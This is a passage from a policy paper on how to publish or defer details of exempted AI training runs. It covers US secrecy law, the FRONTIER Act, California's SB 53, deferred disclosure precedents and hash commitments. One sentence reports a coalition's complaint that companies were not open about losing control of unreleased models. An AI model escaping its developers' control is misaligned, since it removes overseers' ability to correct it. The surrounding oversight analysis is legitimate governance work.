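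In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. Three justices would also have required genuine harm.

The ruling makes it easier for agencies to withhold facts about AI training. Most developers keep the FLOP of their runs private. If a company gave the figure to an agency that had promised secrecy, the agency could withhold it without proving that disclosure would help a competitor. A separate provision Congress added in 2016 still requires agencies to identify a foreseeable harm to an interest the exemption protects, and courts have disagreed about how much this adds to what agencies must show for business information.

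If an agency refuses a request, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue, and the agency has to justify its decision in court. The company can also sue to prevent a release. Outsiders therefore have a better procedure under US federal law than under Californian law, though the *Argus Leader* ruling gives them weaker arguments.

Exemption 4 applies only to information the government obtained from someone else, so it would not normally cover an inspector's own finding that a run had broken its terms. If the finding repeated the developer's figures, the agency could remove them and release the rest.

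Congress recently chose to keep closely related records, those on export licences, confidential. An export licence permits a sale that the law would otherwise forbid, much as an exemption would permit a training run. *H. R. 1316* requires the government to report to Congress the name and location of the foreign buyer, the estimated value, the decision on each application, and the results of later checks on how buyers use the goods. The bill exempts all of this from public disclosure except the aggregate statistics, so the public can learn how often the government approves applications but not who is involved in each one.

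### Voluntary commitments and an unpublished rulebook

Since the 2023 order ended, federal oversight has relied mostly on agreements with companies. In August 2026 the White House and the leading developers agreed on a voluntary framework under which the government can review advanced models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. A company cannot easily prepare for a review whose rules it has not read, and outsiders cannot check whether reviewers treat companies equally.

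On 29 September six companies signed a further set of promises, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump called "morally binding". According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, they agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, strengthen internal controls and hire independent auditors. An independent committee of each company's board would review progress reports. Duball mentions no duty to publish the audits or the reports, and no means of enforcement.

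Sending such reports to the board committee makes sense if the aim is to improve a company's management. The committee would be much less useful for detecting misuse of an exemption, because its directors have the same commercial interest in the training run as the managers they supervise.

Two weeks before the companies signed, a coalition of organisations warned the Senate about relying on promises of this kind. In a letter published by one of the signatories, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), the coalition welcomed recent voluntary disclosures but argued that they reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". It also complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. A law that required reports only on released products would miss those incidents.

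### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has called existing federal governance "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*, 2026). The bill is the most detailed American proposal on what developers would have to publish. As of early December 2026, it was not law and Trahan had revised it. The details below come from the July version (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

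The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years; for a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

A large developer would have to file a yearly statement with a new Under Secretary of Commerce to develop or operate such a model. The statement would give the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed, which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls a public registry. The registry would list companies, not models or training runs, so a developer's entry would stay the same however many exempted runs it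 carried out.

The public would learn about an individual model mainly from the report its developer publishes when releasing it, which would cover the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. A developer that supplied the model to a customer in confidence for security reasons could postpone publication, but would have to send the report to the Under Secretary at once. The list of required contents does not mention FLOP.

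Some information about unreleased models could still become public. A very large developer would have to hire a licensed outside assessor, whose work would also cover models the company uses only internally. The assessor would report at least every six months, and the developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Of the rules discussed here, this one is the most likely to reveal an unreleased model to the public.

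### Who checks the redactions

Under the July bill, developers could redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, their methods of preventing risks, public safety or national security. They could redact the assessor's report only "to the extent reasonably necessary". In the published version, they had to describe what kind of material was missing and justify removing it.

A developer that redacted one of its own reports would also have to send the Under Secretary the complete version and keep the redacted information for at least five years. It would have to show the complete assessor's report to the Under Secretary or the Attorney General on request. Federal officials could then notice if a company had hidden an embarrassing test result by calling it a trade secret.

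The Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state's attorney general could request a review of any redaction in an assessor's report that they thought too broad. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether the redaction followed the rules. Journalists, competitors and foreign governments could not request a review. The procedure does not cover the reports that accompany a model's release, where a false impression could do just as much harm.

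The bill exempts assessment reports and supporting materials from freedom of information requests, but the drafting may be faulty. A secrecy clause written after 2009 qualifies under Exemption 3 only if it cites that exemption specifically. The July bill cites the whole freedom of information section instead. A requester could argue that the clause fails, although a court might decide that Congress made its intention clear enough. Exemption 4 would still protect much of the material.

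Reports of serious incidents would go to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. Large developers would also send a summary of the risks from their internal models, normally every three months. Officials could read these reports only if they needed to know the contents. From 2028 the Under Secretary would give Congress and the president a yearly report on incidents, with the companies' names removed.

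### The revised bill and its two rivals

Trahan released a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own transparency rules on catastrophic risks, and its summary named California's law as a target. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three main bills now overrides stronger state laws. California's publication requirements would therefore probably remain in force.

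Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service reported he was introducing on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its three sponsors announced in a November press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let a federal centre require limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development.

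The comparison by Hashim and colleagues focuses on powers to test and stop models and mentions no rules on what the public would see. Those rules would matter a great deal under both MONITOR and SAFE. A list of approvals under MONITOR would resemble a register of exemptions more than FRONTIER's list of companies would, because each entry would record a decision about one model. Under SAFE, the limit on inputs could be a limit on FLOP. If that limit differed between companies and stayed secret, nobody outside the government could tell whether a very large run had broken it or had permission.

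### California's published reports

California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, also applies above 10^26 FLOP. It requires large developers (those with yearly revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. According to the law firm ZwillGen, every developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and state whether outsiders took part.

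Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This qualification addresses a real difficulty, because describing a redaction can reveal the information it protects. METR had the same difficulty when it tried to describe what Anthropic had removed from its report. But the qualification also lets a company write almost nothing. If a company writes "We removed two pages for security reasons", the reader cannot tell whether this is an honest description or an evasion.

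SB 53 requires the developer to keep the redacted information for five years but, unlike the FRONTIER Act, does not require it to send the state a complete copy. Only California's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The public has no procedure for challenging a redaction.

A separate set of reports goes to the state's emergency services office, Cal OES. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must briefly describe the incident and state whether it involved internal use of a model. Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

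These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office and the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Goodwin lists no international agencies or foreign governments among the recipients, so California could not simply forward its files to a granting body.

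Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish an anonymized, aggregated summary of the incidents each year. During the law's first year, the public record therefore depended almost entirely on what developers published. The September letter to the Senate, written more than eight months after the law took effect, still complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into whether companies kept their safety commitments.

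The yearly summary may not help much, because so few developers are above the threshold that the office would have to describe incidents vaguely to keep them anonymous. Combining entries works better for thousands of export licences than it would for a handful of incidents or exempted runs.

### Runs that fall below the thresholds

The thresholds in these laws would miss many runs that a moratorium would cover. Under a ban starting at 10^24 FLOP, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, a run of 5×10^24 would need an exemption but would be too small to trigger any of the notification duties, unless the Commission designated the model individually. A run of 3×10^25 for a general-purpose model would meet the EU threshold but not California's.

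The EU, Californian and FRONTIER Act rules all cover general-purpose models, so a system that only reads hospital scans or steers a car would fall outside them however much computation its training used. The draft agreements would exempt these kinds of system. A register therefore could not draw its medical and transport entries from existing notifications.

Even the leading companies may cross the American threshold less often than lawmakers expected. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so SB 53 would not require a report when the company releases them, although Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. If algorithms keep improving, the threshold should be lowered, but the July version of FRONTIER would only let officials raise it.

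California's legislators foresaw part of this problem. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or less advanced models, may come to pose significant catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need further laws.

### China's lists of registered services

China publishes lists more regularly than either the EU or the United States. Its internet regulator requires companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. It periodically publishes the registrations, typically with the service, company, province, registration number and date. It had listed 302 such services by the end of 2024. Companies also submit safety assessments, which stay private. A government can therefore routinely publish the name and date of each permission without revealing how a model works.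 But the lists cover only services, so a company that trains a model only for research does not have to register it.

### Whether a public entry would be lawful

None of these laws would prevent a state from agreeing to a public register, but several would prevent officials from filling it with information they already hold. Suppose an American company tells the AI Office in Brussels that its run will take 3×10^25 FLOP, and later receives an exemption for further training. The AI Office could not simply copy the figure into a public entry, because it obtained the figure under Article 78. The granting body, however, could ask the company for the figure and publish it under the moratorium's rules.

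The register should therefore collect its own information, and applicants should know from the start which parts will become public. American law gives a strong reason for this. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker had given the government trade secrets in order to sell its products. The Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep secret, but not for disclosing data the company submitted after the law openly provided for disclosure, because the company knew the terms and applied anyway. A developer that requested an exemption under published rules would be in much the same position.

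An American official would also need clear legal authority to publish the entry, since federal employees can be prosecuted for revealing trade secrets without it. A law implementing the moratorium could provide that authority by listing the facts the government must publish. The list would also weaken any later claim under Exemption 4, because the government would not have promised the company to keep those facts secret. In the EU, an international agreement that the Union has joined takes priority over ordinary legislation, so a moratorium could override Article 78 for the fields it names.

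Some fields of a register entry would be harder to publish legally than others. The holder's name and a broad purpose should cause little trouble, since companies and governments already publish similar facts about chemicals and drug trials. Developers usually keep a run's FLOP private, so publishing even a range would need an explicit rule. A finding that a run broke its terms is harder to call a trade secret because it comes from inspectors, but in the EU, Article 78 could delay its publication during an investigation. Removing names, as California does in incident summaries, would defeat the purpose of the entry, because other governments need to know whose run has permission.

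National security would remain the broadest ground for refusing disclosure. The EU treaties let a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure harmful to its essential security interests, and American freedom of information law exempts properly classified records. A government could use either rule to keep a defence ministry's exempted run out of the register, unless the moratorium made publication a condition of the exemption. In that case, the government would have to publish the run or give up the exemption.

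The table compares the main rules, using the July text of the FRONTIER Act:

| | EU AI Act | US order of 2023 and draft rule (revoked or abandoned) | FRONTIER Act (not law) | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | General-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Training or planned training above 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for biological data | General-purpose model above 10^26 FLOP; extra duties by revenue and spending | General-purpose model above 10^26 FLOP; extra duties by revenue |
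| Recipient | AI Office | Commerce Department | Under Secretary of Commerce | Cal OES |
| What officials receive | Proof that the model meets the threshold; technical documentation on request | Training plans, security measures, holders of the weights, test results | Company details, incidents, internal risks, complete assessments on request | Incidents and summaries of internal risks |
| What becomes public | List of models; summary of training data | Nothing | List of companies, safety frameworks, release reports, redacted assessments | Safety frameworks, release reports, yearly anonymous summary from 2027 |
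| Main grounds for withholding | Trade secrets, investigations, security | A company's request for confidentiality | Trade secrets, risk-prevention methods, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security |
| Who can challenge secrecy | Anyone who requests a document, then the courts or the Ombudsman | Anyone who requests a record, then the courts, with poor prospects | Federal and participating state officials, for assessments | The state attorney general |
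| Public trace of a safety run whose model is never released | Probably none | None | Possibly a redacted passage in an assessment | Probably none |

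## Publishing after a delay

Trade secret and security laws mostly divide facts into those the public may see and those it may not. Deferral adds a third option, publishing a fact later, when rivals should have much less use for it. Meanwhile, the officials who approve an exempted run and the developer that carries it out know that outsiders will eventually read about it.

Knowing this will only restrain them if they believe the release will really happen. That depends largely on what ends the delay.

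### How a delay can end

A deferral can end on a fixed date, after an event, or when an official stops renewing it. American law has an example of each:

| What ends the delay | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed period | The central bank names the banks it lent to about two years after each loan | The period may be wrong for a particular case |
| An event | It names the borrowers in an emergency lending programme one year after the programme ends | The event may come very late or never |
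| A decision not to renew | The patent office keeps an invention secret for a year at a time | Renewal can become routine |

For a training run, the event that triggers publication could be the end of the run, the deployment of the model or the expiry of the exemption. Deployment would be a sensible trigger for releasing test scores, because rivals can then test the model themselves. But the developer controls the deployment date and, as with the American rule on medical devices, the trigger may never occur. The expiry of the exemption is harder to manipulate, as long as extending the exemption does not also extend the secrecy.

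Finke finds a similar trade-off in how a moratorium could end. Everyone can verify that a fixed date has passed, but the date may have little to do with the remaining danger. A condition such as progress in safety research would follow the danger more closely, but governments could disagree about whether it had been met.

If publication depends on an event, the rule also needs a deadline in case that event is never formally declared. The Federal Reserve Act, as reproduced by the Federal Reserve, treats an emergency lending programme as having ended 24 months after its last loan, even if nobody formally closes it. The details must be published within a year of the programme's end, and so within three years of that loan. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that the Federal Reserve released all 9,812 transactions from its 2023 emergency programme when the programme ended in March 2025, although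 the Act would have let it wait another year.

### Two years for bank loans

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, makes short-term loans to banks through its discount window. A bank may need one because its money is tied up in mortgages and business loans that it cannot quickly sell. If depositors hear about the loan, they may conclude that the bank is failing and withdraw their savings, which could make it fail. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *No Changes Recommended to Freedom of Information Act Exemption* (2013) gives the example of Northern Rock, a British bank. In 2007 the news that the Bank of England would support it came out a day early, and the run on the bank stopped only after the government guaranteed deposits.

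Since 2010, the Act has required the central bank to publish each discount window loan on the last day of the eighth calendar quarter after the quarter in which it made the loan. Loans made on 1 January and 31 March 2023 became public on 31 March 2025, after 27 and 24 months. Each entry names the borrower and gives the amount, interest rate and collateral. Until publication, these details are exempt from freedom of information requests. The central bank's chair may release them earlier if this would serve the public interest without harming the lending, but the Act gives no power to delay publication.

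Researchers still get complete loan data after the delay. *The Fed's Discount Window* (Ackon and Ennis, 2017) used these data to study more than 16,000 loans. In the meantime, the central bank publishes weekly totals without names, which can mislead people. Borrowing reached a record high in March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, and observers could have concluded that many banks were in trouble. Loan data released in 2025 showed that First Republic Bank, which failed in May 2023, did most of the borrowing (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). A register that published only the total computation of all exempted runs could cause the same error, because people could mistake one very large run for a general increase.

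Totals can also reveal too much. The central bank used to publish weekly borrowing for each of its 12 districts, and a sudden rise in a district with few large banks could point to the borrower. It now publishes only the national total.

It is less clear whether two years is long enough. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024), in *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, found that between 2014 and 2024 many banks borrowed from other banks at a higher rate than the discount window charged, which suggests that they were paying to avoid it. In the year after First Republic failed, small American banks paid more than the window's rate on over half of their overnight borrowing from other banks, by an average of 0.13 percentage points. Some economists blame the delayed publication of names, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because banks were already avoiding the window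 before 2010, when names were not published at all.

Beyhaghi and Gerlach (2023), in *Adverse Selection in Central Bank Lending*, suggest that secrecy may be part of the problem. They studied loans from 2003 to 2019 and found that neither investors nor bank supervisors punished banks for borrowing. Because the data were confidential, other banks could not see this and went on fearing a penalty that did not exist. This explanation is weaker for recent years, because many banks still avoid the window even though they can now study the published loans.

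Old information can keep some of its value. In 2011, after news organisations won a lawsuit, the central bank published details of its discount window loans from the financial crisis, by then one to four years old. Kleymenova (2013), in *Consequences of Mandated Bank Liquidity Disclosures*, found that over four days the shares of banks that had borrowed gained 1.1% relative to those of similar banks that had not. Investors evidently still learned something, and they seem to have found it reassuring. The banks nevertheless responded by holding more cash and similar assets, apparently to avoid needing the window again.

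Congress may revisit the problem. *Discount Window Preparedness Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from Senator Warner's office, describes a bill that would require the central bank to review its weekly reports and study why banks avoid the window, but the summary does not mention the two-year rule.

Delayed publication would probably deter fewer exemption applicants than bank borrowers, because a bank that dislikes publicity can borrow elsewhere at a slightly higher rate, while a developer under a moratorium has no lawful alternative to an exemption. The applicants it did deter might include safety researchers whose results would embarrass their employer.

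### Eighteen months for patents

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for a public description of the invention. The United States used to publish the description only when it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. If the patent office rejected the application or the inventor withdrew it, the public never saw the description. Under a 1999 law, the office now publishes most applications 18 months after filing, however long the examination takes.

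Twenty-six Nobel laureates opposed the American move to publishing patent applications after 18 months, arguing that it would harm inventors. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions, which Europe had always published after 18 months. After the change, later patents cited the American ones 14.7% more often over ten years, and the first citations arrived at least a quarter sooner. Inventors also abandoned fewer applications, and very similar patents overlapped less, which suggests that fewer teams were unknowingly repeating each other's work. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) found that companies licensed biomedical inventions about ten months earlier after the change.

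Under a moratorium, some of this spread would be a drawback, as with the lessons that rivals draw from failed drug trials. Publication in the United States made other inventors use inventions more, even though the European office had already published the same inventions. A method that a developer has described in an obscure paper could likewise spread faster once it appears in an official register that every competitor reads. However, publishing the results of safety experiments earlier could save other developers from applying for an exemption to repeat the same run.

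One exception to the 18-month rule in the U.S. Code (2011) lets an inventor opt out by certifying that they will not seek a patent in any country that publishes applications after 18 months. The inventor can then keep the invention secret until the patent office grants the patent, but gives up protection in most foreign markets. A register could also require developers to give something up for extra secrecy, for example by counting a longer deferral against their next application.

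The other main exception is the secrecy order. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency believes publication would harm national security, the office must keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. The order lasts a year, and the office must renew it whenever the agency finds the national interest still requires secrecy. There is no limit on renewals. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation.

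Officials impose far more secrecy orders than they lift. The figures in FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* add up to 674 new orders and 81 cancelled ones in the five fiscal years to 2024, when 6,471 were in force. FAS (2017) notes that agencies renew most orders year after year. This is unsurprising because the agency that requested an order also decides whether to renew it, and gains little from letting it lapse.

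During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders for more than 11,000 patent applications, then lifted them together when the war ended. Gross concludes in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that the orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. But companies that received them moved their patenting into other fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960, and other inventions built less on the hidden work.

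A mass release would be much riskier at the end of a moratorium. If every deferral expired when the agreement did, developers would receive several years of each other's methods on the day they could start large runs again.

Someone other than the government or company that wants the secrecy should decide whether to renew an exempted run's deferral, and there should be a maximum number of renewals. Otherwise a one-year deferral could easily become permanent.

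### How fast a secret ages

The value of a bank loan as news fades as the bank repays it and its finances change. A training method loses its value to a rival when the rival finds something as good. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years a rival that started level with the average needs r^t times less computation than before. It matches a developer with a k-fold lead when r^t = k, which gives:

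t = ln k / ln r

A rival improving sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, would match a threefold lead in ln 3 / ln 6 = 0.61 years, or a little over seven months. The developer may have moved further ahead by then, but the confidential file would describe only the older method, so a deferral of about seven months might seem enough.

However, a moratorium would probably slow research as well as training. Researchers often need large experiments to find out whether a new method works, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would also limit medium-sized runs to approved techniques. Finke expects algorithms to go on improving under a limit on computation, but nobody knows how fast. The table shows how long a lead would last at different speeds:

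| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time to match a threefold lead | Time to match a sixfold lead |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 7 months | 12 months |
| Threefold | 12 months | 20 months |
| 2.4-fold (half the speed of sixfold) | 15 months | 24 months |
| 1.5-fold | 33 months | 53 months |

Suppose the granting body sets a seven-month deferral based on the sixfold rate, and research then slows to half that speed. When the file is published, the developer's method will still be about 1.7 times as efficient as what its rivals have, and they will gain that advantage. The more a moratorium slows research, the longer an undisclosed method remains dangerous to publish. If research stopped altogether, r would be 1 and the method would keep its full advantage indefinitely.

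The granting body could deal with part of this by measuring the rate of improvement each year and adjusting the deferral, but it should use the same period for every run. If it calculated a separate period from each developer's lead, rivals could reverse the formula and work out the lead it was trying to hide. For example, if the deferral were 12 months and the rate of improvement were sixfold a year, they could infer that the developer had a sixfold lead.

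The formula also assumes a rival that keeps up with the average. A government with a hidden cluster and a weak research team might be years behind, so it could still learn from a method that every leading company already knew. Information about old bank loans becomes outdated for everyone at the same time, but a training method can stay dangerous in some hands long after the leading companies have matched it. The granting body might therefore have to withhold some methods for as long as the moratorium lasts. Delayed publication is better suited to facts that mainly matter to competitors, such as a commercial partner's name or the exact FLOP count.

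### The cost of waiting

The run of 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example took 60 days. If it began on the day of the decision and the public first heard of it seven months later, the model would have been finished for about five months. With the two-year delay used for discount window loans, it would have been finished for about 22 months. In either case, an objection would come too late to stop the run. Publishing a bad lending decision late does much less harm, because banks usually repay these loans quickly, often the next day.

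A long delay also weakens the pressure on officials. The people who approved a run may have left their posts before anyone reads the file. A government that planned to abandon the moratorium within a year would hardly worry about a disclosure due in two years.

A register should immediately publish the facts that outsiders need to object in time, above all that an exemption exists and who holds it. European regulators allowed long deferrals for clinical trials, but still made the trials' existence public at once. A register could safely delay publishing supporting details, provided that inspectors can read them throughout the delay.

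The rules should also let the granting body publish early, as the chair of the Federal Reserve can. It would have good reason to do so if an inspector found that a run had broken its terms. A leak would also be a good reason, because publishing would let officials answer questions about the real document. Leaks are likely if the delay is long. For example, a research institute revealed the secret decisions on Iran's uranium less than eight months after the commission made them.

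### Proving that nobody has changed the file

A delay gives officials time to rewrite the record, for example by broadening a run's stated purpose after the developer has departed from it. A hash commitment would expose such a change without revealing the file early. It works as follows:

1. On the day of the decision, the granting body completes the confidential file and adds a long random number to it.
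2. A computer runs the file and the number through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any document into a short code. With SHA-256, a common standard, the code has 64 characters.
3. The granting body publishes the code in the public entry. Other governments and journalists keep copies, so that nobody can quietly replace it.
4. When the deferral ends, the granting body publishes the file and the random number. Anyone can run them through the same function and compare the result with the original code.

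The same document always gives the same SHA-256 code, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its code, or to find two documents with the same code. If the published file's code matches the one recorded on the day of the decision, the file has not changed since.

The random number prevents rivals from guessing what the file contains. If the file held only a FLOP figure between 10^24 and 10^27, rounded to two significant digits, a rival could compute the code for each of the 270 possible figures and see which matched. Adding 30 possible companies, 20 purposes and 365 start dates gives about 59 million combinations, which an ordinary computer could still check within minutes. A random number of 256 binary digits has about 10^77 possible values, and the rival would have to try all of them with every guess. Each file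 needs a new number, and the granting body must keep it secret until the release. Inspectors should hold a copy, because nobody could check the file without it.

If some parts of the file had to stay secret longer than others, a single code for the whole file would be hard to use, because removing even one paragraph changes the code. The granting body could instead divide the file into parts, such as purpose, computation, site and method, and compute a code for each part using a different random number. It would then compute one overall code from the list of part codes and publish only that. To release the computation figures after a year, it would publish that part, its random number and the codes of the other parts. Readers could then confirm that the figures belonged to the original file without seeing the method.

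Each exemption should have only one code on the day of the decision. If the granting body could publish several, it could prepare a different version of the file for each and later reveal the most flattering one. When a developer changes its plan, the register should add a new dated code and keep the old one.

A hash commitment cannot force anyone to release the file, although a missed release date would be obvious. It also cannot prove that the file was true. If a developer reported 10^25 FLOP but used five times as much, the file with the false figure would still match its hash. Only inspectors who had checked the chips and the training records could find the lie, and their report would need its own commitment.

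## Publishing refusals and the reasons for decisions

A register of exemptions normally lists only the requests that succeeded. A refused request leaves no run to record, no expiry date and no file to be released later. The Stockholm register of chemicals avoids this problem because states register themselves. A body that decides case by case will sometimes refuse requests, and the public may never learn of these refusals unless the rules require the body to publish them.

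### What a list of grants leaves out

A register that lists only exempted runs doesn't show how often each group's requests succeed. Suppose it lists ten runs, eight by American and Chinese companies and two by companies elsewhere. If the American and Chinese companies made 16 requests and the others made four, half of each group's requests succeeded. The list would look the same if the American and Chinese companies had made eight requests and the others 20, although all of the first group's requests would have succeeded and only a tenth of the second's.

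Equal success rates would not prove equal treatment, because one group's requests might be better. Readers also need the body's reasons for both grants and refusals to judge whether it treats similar cases the same way.

A list of grants also can't show whether the body ever refuses an application. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, examined research on dangerous pathogens in *High Risk Research* (2026). Officials at FDA, the US drug regulator, told GAO that the agency had not turned down any pathogen research because of its risks. They had not published information about their reviews because no rule required it. The lack of refusals could be due to careful applicants or lax reviewers.

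A count of refusals can mislead too. European governments publish such counts for arms exports, and the Council of the European Union's *Twenty-Seventh Annual Report* (2026) on those exports warns that a low number does not show how strict a policy is. Companies usually know the policy and don't apply for a licence they expect a government to refuse. A granting body could also keep its count low by privately advising weak applicants to withdraw. The count should therefore include withdrawn requests and those the body approved only after cutting the amount of computation.

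### Why a granting body might stay silent

An application for an exempted run describes what a developer wants to try next. If the granting body publishes a detailed refusal, competitors can pursue the idea in smaller runs or save it until the moratorium ends. American officials have kept reviews of pathogen research private partly for this reason. WHYY's *How much should the public be told about research into risky viruses?*, an NPR report from 2020, explains that secrecy before a funding decision keeps other researchers from stealing an idea and lets reviewers criticise it frankly.

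A published refusal can also alert rivals to a dangerous method. If experts who have read the whole file conclude that a method is too hazardous to try, a rival will infer that it probably works. Reviews of pathogen experiments raise the same difficulty. Rebecca Moritz, a biosafety official at the University of Wisconsin, told NPR that the review documents had to explain how someone could misuse the research.

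Publishing refusals might also deter applications. A refusal could alarm investors or embarrass a company, so a developer might not apply to run a valuable safety experiment if approval were uncertain. Deterring frivolous applications would be welcome, but the granting body could not easily tell whether the applications it lost were frivolous or valuable.

Officials can often protect a company's plans by removing a few details. A dangerous method is harder to protect, because the reason for the refusal may itself be the information that would help a rival.

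### Methyl bromide: published requests and explained cuts

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, comes closest to full disclosure. From 2005, it banned developed countries from producing methyl bromide, a fumigant for soil and stored food, except for uses that the parties agree are critical. Governments request exemptions, an expert committee evaluates the requests, and the parties decide.

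*Evaluations of 2006 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Matters* (2006), from the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), reports that in one round fourteen parties submitted 60 requests for 2007, totalling 2,557 tonnes, and 30 for 2008, totalling 7,098 tonnes. The requesting government had to prove its need. If the committee proposed a cut or a refusal, it had to explain why, cite the studies it relied on, and indicate where an alternative had worked in similar circumstances. If a government argued that the alternatives cost too much, the committee had to state that argument and answer it.

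The committee also published standard assumptions, such as how much fumigant a field needs. A government that requested more than the standard could see whether its request was cut because of the general rule or because of its own circumstances. The same approach would suit medical training runs. The granting body could publish how much computation a model for reading scans normally needs, and explain its decisions only when they depart from that figure.

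Disagreements within the committee were public too. The members agreed on all but four American requests out of the 90. Four of the 31 members present wrote a minority report because they disagreed with their colleagues about how quickly farmers could adopt alternatives. The report names the committee's members and their countries, but their detailed declarations of interest stayed internal.

Even this much openness left out the size of existing stocks, which mattered because the treaty allows new production only if those stocks are insufficient. American chemical companies held large stocks. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) knew how much they had but treated the figure as confidential at the companies' request. NRDC, an environmental group, sued to obtain the figure in 2004, when other EPA documents already suggested a stock of at least 22 million pounds.

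The EPA released the data in September 2006, after chemical companies dropped lawsuits to block it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Has Been Stockpiling Banned Pesticide*, the companies held 22 million pounds (about 10,000 tonnes) at the end of 2005. That was about a year's supply for approved users, who had consumed 21 million pounds that year. The data also showed that farmers outside the approved categories had used about 2.5 million pounds, which was legal because the companies had produced the stock before the ban.

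EPA argued that farmers needed a reserve in case production stopped. NRDC replied that other governments could not tell the United States to use its stock first, because they had not known its size. NRDC's *Chemical Companies Rake in Millions Producing Unnecessary Ozone-Depleting Chemical* reports that the group then sent its analysis to the treaty's delegates. The parties approved about 5,400 tonnes for the United States for 2008, roughly a sixth less than it had sought. The experts' technical objections may explain the cut, so the effect of the stockpile figures is unclear.

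The expert committee could give careful reasons for every cut and still leave other governments unable to judge the total. For training runs, the equivalent of the stockpile would be an unused computation allowance or an existing model that could serve the same purpose. The granting body should ask about both and state in its reasons whether it checked.

Requests for methyl bromide exemptions have almost ended. *Decision XXXVI/8* of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol gave Canada the only exemption for 2025, 2.85 tonnes for strawberry plants, and Canada promised not to request one for 2026. Better alternatives made this decline possible, and publishing where they worked may have helped other growers adopt them.

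### FDA's letters refusing drugs

When FDA decides it cannot approve a drug application in its present form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems. On 10 July 2025, FDA published more than 200 of these letters, which it described as responses to applications from 2020 to 2024.

The first batch revealed less than its size suggested. FDA had since approved all the drugs concerned and had already published most of the letters in its approval files (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). Many of the letters had redactions, some covering several paragraphs, and one letter dated from 2008 (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases ‘initial batch’ of more than 200 drug rejection letters*).

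*Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) reports that a second release on 4 September contained 89 letters from 2024 onwards about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. FDA had never before made such letters public, and it promised to release new ones promptly.

*FDA Publishes More Than 200 Complete Response Letters* (Hollan, 2025) reports that FDA's leaders said companies had misled others about why the agency had turned them down. Their evidence came from 2015, when FDA researchers compared confidential letters with the companies' press releases and found that the companies left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. When FDA had asked for a new clinical trial, companies failed to mention it about 40% of the time. Publishing the letters lets investors and doctors make the same comparison.

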